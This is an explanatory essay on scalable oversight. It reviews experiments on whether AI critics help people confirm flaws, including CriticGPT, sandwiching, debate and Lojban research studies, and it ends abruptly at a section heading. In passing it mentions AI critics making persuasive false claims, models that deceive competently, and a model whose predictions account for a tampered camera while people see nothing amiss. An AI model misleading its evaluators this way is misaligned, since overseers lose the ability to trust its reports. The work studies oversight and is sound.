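# Whether AI critics can teach evaluators enough to confirm deep flaws

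## What must an evaluator do to confirm a flaw that an AI critic reports?

An AI critic is an AI system that reports flaws in a computer program, proof, scientific paper or other work by a person or another AI system. The evaluator is the person who decides whether each reported flaw is real. This is often easy. If the critic reports that a summary gets a character's name wrong, the evaluator can look up the name. The decision is hard when recognizing the flaw requires knowledge the evaluator lacks. The evaluator must then gain that knowledge, find a way to check the claim without it, or take the critic's word.

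AI critics are part of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both definitions and argues that the shortage of supervision will become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and that volume could overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for an expert to understand. The two problems call for different help, because a reviewer who is short of time mostly needs to know where to look, but one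 who lacks knowledge may look at the flaw and not recognize it.

### Recursive reward modelling

The clearest case for AI critics comes from a training proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Reward modelling is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for success. People give feedback on what the system does, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to increase its predicted score. This works only while people can judge the results, and they cannot easily judge machine code, a folded protein or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

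Leike and colleagues therefore proposed applying the method recursively. Developers train a first agent, A₁, on unaided human feedback. At each later step *k*, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate the output of the new agent, Aₖ. This help can consist of background information, summaries or answers to smaller questions that the user has split off. In one of their examples, an agent writes research papers, and the user evaluates each paper with the help of a critic, another agent that reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reports them accurately.

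The scheme depends on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging a bare "yes" is about as hard as finding the answer. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. A flaw report is a yes-or-no answer, so confirming it depends heavily on this argument. The argument is plausible when the evaluator already has the concepts that the explanation uses, but whether it holds when the evaluator lacks them is an open question.

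Mistakes at this point may carry over to later steps. As *k* grows, the user does less of the evaluation and relies more on other agents, and Leike and colleagues left open whether errors build up along the chain. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled a similar chain, in which trusted AI systems oversee stronger ones that then become the trusted overseers of the next step. With a fixed capability gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games, and it fell further for stronger systems. The overseers were AI systems playing games, so the figures don't carry over to people, but they give some reason not to assume that errors cancel out.

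Other methods assign the work of checking differently. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge, and in process supervision, people or models grade each step of reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank these methods for agents in real use. All of them eventually need someone to judge a claim about a flaw.

### Three things a critic can offer

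In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the idea at OpenAI with models that wrote critiques of summaries. In its announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI said it wanted such assistants to point out flaws, help people understand what is going on, and answer their questions. The experiment mostly tested the first of these. Evaluators understood the summaries well and needed about ten minutes for each, so there was little to teach them, but the critiques did help them notice flaws they would have missed.

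An AI critic can point out a flaw, teach the evaluator to see it, or provide evidence that the evaluator can check without being taught. An example from medical statistics illustrates the differences.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 have condition A and 100 have condition B. The two are independent, so having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. This means 10 people have both conditions, 90 have only A, 90 have only B, and 810 have neither. The town's hospital admits the 190 people who have at least one. Researchers study these patients to learn whether B changes the risk of A. They find A in 10% of the patients with B and 100% of the patients without B, and conclude that B protects against A.

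| Who is counted | People with B who have A | People without B who have A |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Whole town | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The conclusion is wrong. The mistake is named after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Berkson pointed out that two diseases can be unrelated in the population and still look related in hospital data, as Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014) recount in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*. The mistake is still not common knowledge, even among researchers. According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, the same problem has major implications for many published studies of that disease, and researchers seldom address it.

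Suppose a critic reads the hospital study and finds the mistake. It could give the evaluator a pointer:

> The conclusion that B protects against A does not follow. The problem is the use of hospital patients as the sample.

It could give an explanation that teaches:

> The hospital admits only people who have A or B, so 100% of patients without B have A, whatever B does to the body. Patients with B qualify for admission whether or not they have A, so A is only as common among them as in the town, at 10%. The gap between 10% and 100% comes from the admission rule. A similar gap can appear whenever people enter a sample by having either of the two things under study.

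Or it could give checkable evidence:

> The whole town includes the 810 people who never entered the hospital. In the town, 10 of the 100 people with B have A, and 90 of the 900 people without B have A, so the rate is 10% in both groups.

The pointer is enough for an evaluator who already knows about Berkson's mistake and had overlooked it. Anyone else learns little from it except that a critic objects. An evaluator may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by agreeing because hospital patients are sicker than other people, which is true but isn't why the comparison fails.

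The explanation lets the evaluator work out why the comparison fails and perhaps recognise the same mistake in another study, which is what makes a critique explanatory. But the evaluator has to follow each step, and a false critique can also come with a well-written explanation.

Checking the count takes less understanding. An evaluator who can work out a percentage can see that B makes no difference in the town, without knowing why the hospital figures looked as they did. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for comparing AI models using evidence of this kind. It defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", an object such as a counterexample or a failing test that certifies the error and that a person can check against a small excerpt of the work. The person upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. A valid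 witness proves that the answer is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the answer is right. The paper also notes that some domains, such as matters of taste, don't have witnesses.

Even in the hospital case, the witness may be unavailable, because researchers with hospital records often have no data on people who stayed at home. A critic could then suggest an experiment with two ten-sided dice. The evaluator rolls them many times, lets a 1 on the first die stand for A and a 1 on the second for B, and discards every roll that contains no 1. In the remaining rolls, the first die shows a 1 whenever the second does not. Neither die affects the other, so the same pattern in the hospital does not prove that B protects against A. The experiment shows that the study's argument fails and teaches the evaluator a little, but it is weaker than the count because it leaves open that B might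 protect against A.

### Confirmation and deference

To confirm a flaw, an evaluator must accept the critic's claim on grounds they have checked themselves, for example by working through the count or the explanation. An evaluator who accepts the claim because of its source, reasoning that the critic is usually right, has deferred to the critic.

Deference can be reasonable. People defer to doctors and pilots every day, and an evaluator who confirms the hospital flaw by counting still trusts whoever compiled the town's records. But it matters which part of the claim the evaluator has checked. In oversight, a verdict that rests wholly on deference adds no information to the critic's report. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless". They point out that Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development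 work in August 2026. In that category a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output, but the definition does not require the person to understand it.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread alone cannot show whether the critique helped everyone see the same real weaknesses or anchored them to the same number.

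*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that when the judge is itself an AI model, it matters whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only summarises them. A critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. The evidence is limited to these five pairings, and none of the judges was a person.

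### Why acceptance proves nothing

Saunders and colleagues warned that evaluators who look at many critiques may start to accept bad ones, so a critique's success at convincing them is not a reliable measure of its quality. They therefore had people write summaries with deliberate flaws and record each flaw, so that there was a known answer to look for.

A full measure needs false claims as well as true ones. Discrimination is the share of true flaw claims that evaluators accept minus the share of false flaw claims that they accept:

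discrimination = P(accept | claim is true) − P(accept | claim is false)

Suppose evaluators without any critique accept 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A persuasive critique raises these rates to 80% and 70%, while one that informs evaluators changes the rates to 70% and 20%. The last two columns of the table assume 100 true and 100 false claims.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Accepted claims that are true |
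|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 110 | 57% |
| Persuasive critique | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 110 | 53% |
| Informative critique | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 150 | 78% |

The persuasive critique doubles acceptance of true claims from 40% to 80%, but discrimination stays at 10 points and the number of correct verdicts stays at 110. An accepted claim is also slightly less likely to be true than before. The informative critique is far more useful, although it convinces fewer people of true flaws and so would look worse in a test that included only true claims.

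Plain accuracy is not a safe substitute for discrimination. If 90 of every 100 claims are true, an evaluator who accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has a discrimination of zero. Elasky and colleagues avoided accuracy because it rewards a judge who always gives the same verdict. Where their critics helped, the judges showed the desired pattern: they endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

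Discrimination is also an imperfect measure. It weighs missed flaws and false alarms equally, although missing a flaw in a bridge design does more harm than wasting an hour on checking. It can also reward deference to the critic. If a critic hedges its false claims and states its true ones firmly, an evaluator can score well by trusting the firm claims. A fair test needs false claims stated as confidently and argued as well as the true ones, and it needs cases where experts have settled which claims are true. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides expert-annotated solutions, with and without flaws, that could be used to build such a test.

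### Deeper flaws, and what teaching would take

A flaw is deep for a particular evaluator if confirming it takes knowledge that the evaluator does not yet have. The hospital flaw is deep for someone who has never come across the idea that the choice of a sample can create a pattern. But it is about as shallow as a deep flaw can be, because the explanation fits in a paragraph and uses only percentages, and a small example shows the whole mistake.

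*Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly a flaw can become harder to confirm. Its example assumes that gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Students who examine 10,000 patient charts find a risk ratio of 1.0, which means that rheumatoid arthritis is equally common with and without gout. Students who examine only the 1,427 patients of the rheumatology clinic find a ratio of 0.11, as though gout protected people from rheumatoid arthritis, because of how those patients were selected. The false result returns if researchers never mention the clinic but require that each gout diagnosis be confirmed by joint aspiration (drawing fluid from the joint with a needle). Rheumatologists perform that procedure more often than family doctors do, so the requirement favors the clinic's patients. To confirm this flaw, an evaluator must understand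 how selecting patients can create a false association, know which doctors perform more joint aspirations, and connect the two.

In harder cases, the ideas the evaluator lacks depend on other ideas they also lack, no small example shows the mistake, and the evaluator may not know enough to see why a piece of evidence is relevant. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, is an extreme case because professional mathematicians have disagreed for years about whether it contains a gap.

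A critic can teach an evaluator to confirm a flaw only if the evaluator can come to understand the flaw from what they already know, and the critic can put the explanation into words. Either condition can fail. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which raises hard economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Their models could also detect some flaws without articulating them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a worse case, in which a model's internal predictions take account of a tampered camera while the people who watch the footage see nothing wrong.

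The evaluator also has to learn the material in the time available. The hospital explanation takes a few minutes. But if understanding the flaw requires a graduate course, even a perfect explanation won't help a reviewer who has one afternoon. The volume of AI output that worries Bodkin and colleagues also leaves less time for each claim.

The evaluator then has to apply the new knowledge correctly, and partial knowledge can lead to mistakes. Samples from clinics don't always mislead, but someone might conclude from the hospital example that they do. Weiskopf and colleagues describe a special clinic that sees all patients with confirmed or suspected arthritis, where having gout doesn't affect who attends. Arthritis is far more common there than elsewhere, but the ratio between patients with and without gout stays at the correct 1.0.

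Finally, someone has to test whether the evaluator has learned the principle, because an evaluator can agree with the critic about the original study just by repeating the critique. Bodkin and colleagues propose that researchers explain their work to independent auditors without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. Another test is to give the evaluator two new cases, the joint-aspiration study and the arthritis-clinic study, each with a confident critique claiming that the way patients entered the sample distorted the risk ratio. The claim is true only of the joint-aspiration study. An evaluator who understands the principle will accept the first critique and reject the second. One who has only memorised that clinic samples mislead will get both wrong, because the flawed study never mentions a clinic and the sound study takes place in one.

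## What have experiments with AI critics shown about evaluators' judgement?

Most experiments with AI critics have counted how many flaws evaluators notice or how many questions they answer correctly. Both numbers can rise without evaluators understanding more, because they may only be noticing flaws they already knew how to recognise, or copying the answers of a system that is usually right.

### Noticing more flaws

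In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, paid workers read summaries that answered a question about a longer text and listed every flaw they could find. Some workers also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the model or by people, and some of the human-written ones contained a planted flaw.

Workers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for workers without them, and took only slightly longer. They also judged more harshly, finding fault with 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54%.

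These flaws were shallow. A typical critique was that a summary of a story's setting should mention that the story takes place in a video game. A worker could confirm this by looking at the text.

It is less clear whether the workers became better at telling good critiques from bad ones. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of assisted workers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of unassisted workers' critiques. Because assisted workers submitted more critiques, the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Measuring how well workers told valid critiques from invalid ones would also require knowing how many invalid critiques they read and rejected.

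Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and took about fifty minutes for each review.

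CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and in 63% on bugs ChatGPT produced by itself. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews. They also attributed it to missing knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, so some of these flaws were deep for the people reviewing them.

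In one example, the critic could probably supply the knowledge a reviewer lacked. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked this by testing whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that someone could get around the test by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who had never thought about this can see that /safedir2 also begins with /safedir. But a reviewer might also leave a comment in place because it sounds expert, and the experiment did not distinguish this from understanding the comment.

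Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments, which is evidence that they could, to some extent, tell bad comments from good ones.

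However, these teams still reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than contractors who worked without CriticGPT. The critic helped people miss fewer flaws, but it also led them to accept more false ones. Part of this tradeoff is hard to avoid, because critics that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more.

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs because they worried that contractors would struggle to check critiques that made obscure claims. A rater who has a description of the bug can see whether the critique mentions it. This makes the scoring more reliable, but it also removes the difficulty that evaluators face in practice, when they have no such description.

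In one test without an answer key, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 24% covers just the answers CriticGPT had flagged and no independent check established which of the lower ratings were deserved.

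### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues measured how far a model's critiques fall short of what it can detect by comparing two ways of choosing between two of its own summaries. In the first, the model scored how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower likelihood. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the summary that these judgements favoured. If the scores select better summaries than the critiques do, the model has responded to something its critiques failed to convey.

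For summaries, the scores did select better, and the gap showed no sign of closing with larger models. The same was true for a type of logic puzzle. The opposite was true for six-digit addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions, so the gap depends on the task.

The gap could arise even if the model reports every flaw it finds. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a worker whose summaries often have flaws, and mark down that worker's summary without finding anything wrong with it. A score based on such a cue could be right more often than not, but it would give the evaluator no specific flaw to confirm.

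McAleese and colleagues used mostly short programs in their experiment on code. They note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not test whether a critic's explanation helps with such bugs.

### Right answers without evaluation

Bowman and colleagues asked whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that is more capable than they are. Their design, called sandwiching, uses tasks on which the system does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants work without expert help, and the researchers then score their answers against the experts' answers (here, existing answer keys).

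Participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model. Some were exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. The others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read within the five-minute limit. Each task had only five participants, and the results exclude one person from each group who had outperformed the model without help.

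| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had without it. Their confidence also rose, from an average of 54% to 80% on the exam questions. Even at the highest possible confidence, the group's combined answers were wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

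The way participants questioned the model may explain why they did so well. They reported asking for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, or putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation to see whether it stayed consistent. If these methods produced the gains, the participants were evaluating what the model told them.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger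 model.

With this strategy, a participant can beat the model without evaluating a single argument. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four options each. They will get about 55 right. Suppose also that the model gets 65% right, whether or not the participant knows the answer. If the participant answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they will score 40 + 39 = 79, which is higher than both their own score and the model's. This only works because the participant knows the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong. Once the model gets all of those questions right, the strategy no longer beats the model, and the participant is of no use as an overseer.

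The transcripts can't show whether questioning the model helped, because hard questions may lead both to long conversations and to wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues claim only that this strategy may explain some of the gains. In the reading task, they found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants couldn't have known the answers in advance, but they still beat the model by about ten points. They often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Participants seem most likely to have really evaluated the model's answers in this task, where the evidence was easiest to check.

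### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer already. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives the full results.

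The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Half of them also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before the conversation. The researchers hoped that seeing both sides would stop these participants from settling on the model's answer too early.

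| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| Participants who questioned the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped people, but they did not outperform it. Those who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model alone, while those who had also read both arguments did about as well as it did. However, the planned tests found no significant advantage for the people who had read the arguments over those who had only questioned the model.

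The arguments did reduce deference to the model. Participants who hadn't read them shifted towards the model's answer by an average amount that would take someone from 50% confidence in it to 83%. For those who had read them, the shift would be from 50% to 74%. Readers of both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. An oversight method should have this effect, but the finding comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. However, the probabilities these readers gave were less accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group trusted the model more firmly, and that the model was right three times out of four in this experiment.

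Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong. Together with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they sided with the model on about 82% of its right answers and at most 63% of its wrong ones. Their discrimination was therefore about 20 points. Copying the model every time would have raised their accuracy to 75% but reduced their discrimination to zero.

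Even the 20 points overstate how well people evaluated what they read. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so participants could have been right just by deferring to it. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its statements, or both. These participants did evaluate what they read, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

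The paper also lists reasons why the experiment may have missed a benefit. Online participants vary in how hard they try, the median time was only about seven minutes per question, and nobody could check the model's claims against an outside source. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Reading one argument for each side is a very short form of debate, and in fuller versions the debaters can also answer each other. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debate on reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues describe the results of this and similar experiments with human debaters as generally mixed. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges were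 more accurate with debate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In this design, judges can't score well by always deferring to the consultant, because they would be right only half the time. But the design also makes consultancy easy to beat. An AI adviser in ordinary use argues for the answer it considers best, and is right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues call this open consultancy, and they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it.

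The debate results may also carry over poorly to deep flaws. The questions came from QuALITY, the same collection that Bowman and colleagues used for their reading task, and college-educated readers of English can answer them if they have time to read the stories. The judges had not read the stories, but the debaters could tell them what was in the text. An evaluator who lacks the concepts needed to understand a proof is in a much worse position, because reading the proof won't be enough.

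### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues tested whether evaluators do better with more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. For each question, participants stated their confidence, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants again knew only that most were right.

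Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed only in the verb, and the guidance was to look up what each verb meant.

An AI critic might offer similar guidance to an evaluator who lacks knowledge, describing what the evaluator would need to find out. Participants with guidance did no better than those without it (73% versus 74% correct, a difference that was not statistically significant). In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, in which the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer, but that wave had only 39 participants.

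More worryingly, participants in both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answer after 20 minutes of research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second wave, when it lost them money.

Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One reasoned that since nothing disputed it, "the only conclusion" was that the AI was correct. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

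This is a bias, even though someone who looks for a contradiction and doesn't find one should become a little more confident. That can't explain a rise in average confidence across the wrong answers. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of each answer, and their research exposes 20% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Their confidence should rise to 79% when they find nothing and fall to zero when they find a contradiction. Across 100 wrong answers, 80 would end at 79% and 20 at zero, so average confidence would drop from 75% to 63%. Since it rose instead, participants must have treated finding no contradiction, or finding minor supporting details, as stronger evidence than it was.

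The guidance was also mediocre. For the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was only 55% even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Many would also have taken a long time to research properly. Recchia and colleagues add that the guidance may have overloaded participants, leading them to work through the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

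Seeing the AI's answer first may harm evaluators' judgement. Recchia and colleagues had ten extra people research the same questions without any AI answer, and they got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence of harm at best, but it does show that some people could find the right answers by themselves.

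Recchia and colleagues got their null results from simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, with non-experts as judges. Better guidance, a full debate or expert judges might do better, and they write that little can be concluded from the results about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The results are also limited evidence about explanatory critiques, because the research questions identified what participants should look up but did not teach it. Still, they count against the idea that an evaluator can fill in the missing knowledge alone once a critic has shown them where to look.

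### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, perhaps a critique of that critique would be easier. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 university graduates, first using only human work. One person saw two answers to a multiple-choice question and gave their own verdict with reasons, which the researchers counted as a critique. The next person saw the answers and two such critiques, then gave a new verdict. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

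Much of this gain comes from having more people work on the question. A critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, and a majority vote among five people answering alone is right on 82% of the mathematics questions. On questions from China's civil service examination, such a vote is right 84% of the time, against 86% for critiques of critiques, a difference of one or two questions on a 64-question test. Critiques of critiques do seem to help in mathematics, but the evidence that they help elsewhere is weak.

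The researchers then replaced the human answers and critiques with those of two Qwen2.5 models. They also used harder tests, on which the models mostly did better than the participants. The table shows how accurate people were at each level.

| Test and model | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
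| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Reading the models' work helped people a great deal, but adding levels did not reliably help. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it fell one level earlier. People were more accurate than the AI output they were judging in ten of the twelve comparisons, which suggests that they did more than copy it, though the margins were often small.

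This result is more optimistic than it looks, because Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Such questions can't show whether critiques make a difference, but the ones the model always gets wrong are the dangerous ones for an overseer. On the remaining questions, the model sometimes found the right answer, so the evaluator could notice a problem when two of its outputs disagreed. If every answer and critique repeats the same mistake, the evaluator has to find it without the model's help.

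### Known answers and reasons

*FindTheFlaws* points out that most work on scalable oversight has scored only the evaluator's verdict, not whether the evaluator found the real flaw. Its expert annotations make it possible to score both. Part of the collection consists of arguments about computer programs in which the verdict on whether the program works is correct but the flaw is misidentified. An evaluator who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict without finding the real flaw. So far, its creators have used the collection to test AI models as critics, and giving the same material to people would be valuable.

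Saunders, McAleese, Bowman, Recchia, Wen and their colleagues also did not test whether participants could judge a new case without the critic. Their experiments show that critics help people notice flaws and that people often defer to AI systems, but not whether anyone learned enough from a critique to confirm the next flaw alone.

The experiments also used models that are now old; the newest one participants worked with was Qwen2.5, from 2024. A stronger critic might explain better and invent fewer flaws. But it would also be right more often, which would tempt evaluators to defer to it more. And it would probably contradict itself less, so evaluators would lose the clue that helped participants most in the conversations with GPT-3.5.

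All these experiments share a limit that newer models would not remove. Researchers need to know the right answer to score an evaluator, so they used bugs a contractor had planted, exam questions with a key, or legal and medical questions experts had checked. Somebody could therefore already confirm every flaw in these experiments. A flaw may have been deep for the participants, but an expert could have explained it to them. If a critic finds a flaw that no expert has recognised, there is no answer key, and nobody can say in advance which evaluators are right to be convinced.

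## How far can an explanation reach when the two sides share little knowledge?

Even when an expert can explain a flaw, how much the evaluator understands depends on how much knowledge the two already share. An explanation has to start from something the evaluator knows. It can fail because the expert never finds such a starting point, or because the evaluator can't follow the steps from there to the flaw.

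### Inferential distance

*Inferential Distance*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before they can get their point across. According to the page, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* claims that people systematically underestimate this number.

How far an explanation can reach depends on what the listener already knows. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned why science prefers simple explanations. Someone without that background would find the remark mildly interesting but not convincing. The biologist would first need to explain why simplicity matters, but tends to assume everyone knows. The biologist may then decide that the listener is stupid,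 and the listener that the biologist is arrogant.

Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary cause. Early humans lived in small bands without writing, so everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who had found an oasis needed to say where it was, but not what an oasis was or why people should drink water. He does not test this conjecture in the essay.

The joint-aspiration study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis shows how an explanation can fail at one step. An evaluator who doesn't see that requiring a confirmed diagnosis also affects which patients are included will think the critic is objecting to careful diagnosis, and more facts about rheumatologists won't correct that.

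If a listener has a 95% chance of following each step of an explanation, and the steps are independent, the chance of following them all is 81% for four steps, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. A conversation should do better because the listener can ask questions. But someone who misunderstood the second step may notice only at the sixth, when neither side knows which step was misunderstood.

### The search for a shared concept

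*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) analyses how an explainer finds a starting point. In one example, an engineer has to explain to a doctor what a random forest is, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The doctor already knows why patients seek second opinions, which would be a good place to begin. But the engineer may begin with the mathematics instead and run out of time before reaching anything the doctor recognises.

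In the mathematical version, the explainer knows *N* concepts. One is the target, which the listener lacks. The listener knows *K* of the others, but neither side knows which ones. The explainer tries its concepts one at a time, without repeating any, until it reaches one that the listener shares. It then connects that concept to the target, and the explanation succeeds. The average number of attempts is:

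expected attempts = *N* / (*K* + 1)

If the explainer tries its other *N* − 1 concepts in random order, the *K* shared concepts divide the unshared ones into *K* + 1 stretches of equal average length. With *N* = 1,000 and *K* = 9, the 990 unshared concepts fall into ten stretches that average 99 concepts each. The explainer therefore fails 99 times on average before its first success, for an average of 100 attempts.

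The average doesn't show how often the explainer runs out of time, so the last column of the table assumes a limit of 50 attempts.

| Shared concepts out of 1,000 | Expected attempts | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5% |
| 4 | 200 | 19% |
| 9 | 100 | 37% |
| 19 | 50 | 63% |
| 99 | 10 | over 99% |

Truong and colleagues describe a critical mass of shared knowledge, below which explanation is difficult. Their formula has no sharp threshold, since doubling *K* + 1 always halves the expected number of attempts. But a deadline has much the same practical effect as a threshold. A listener who shares 99 concepts will almost certainly get an explanation in time, while one who shares only a few probably won't.

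### Why honest people may stop trying

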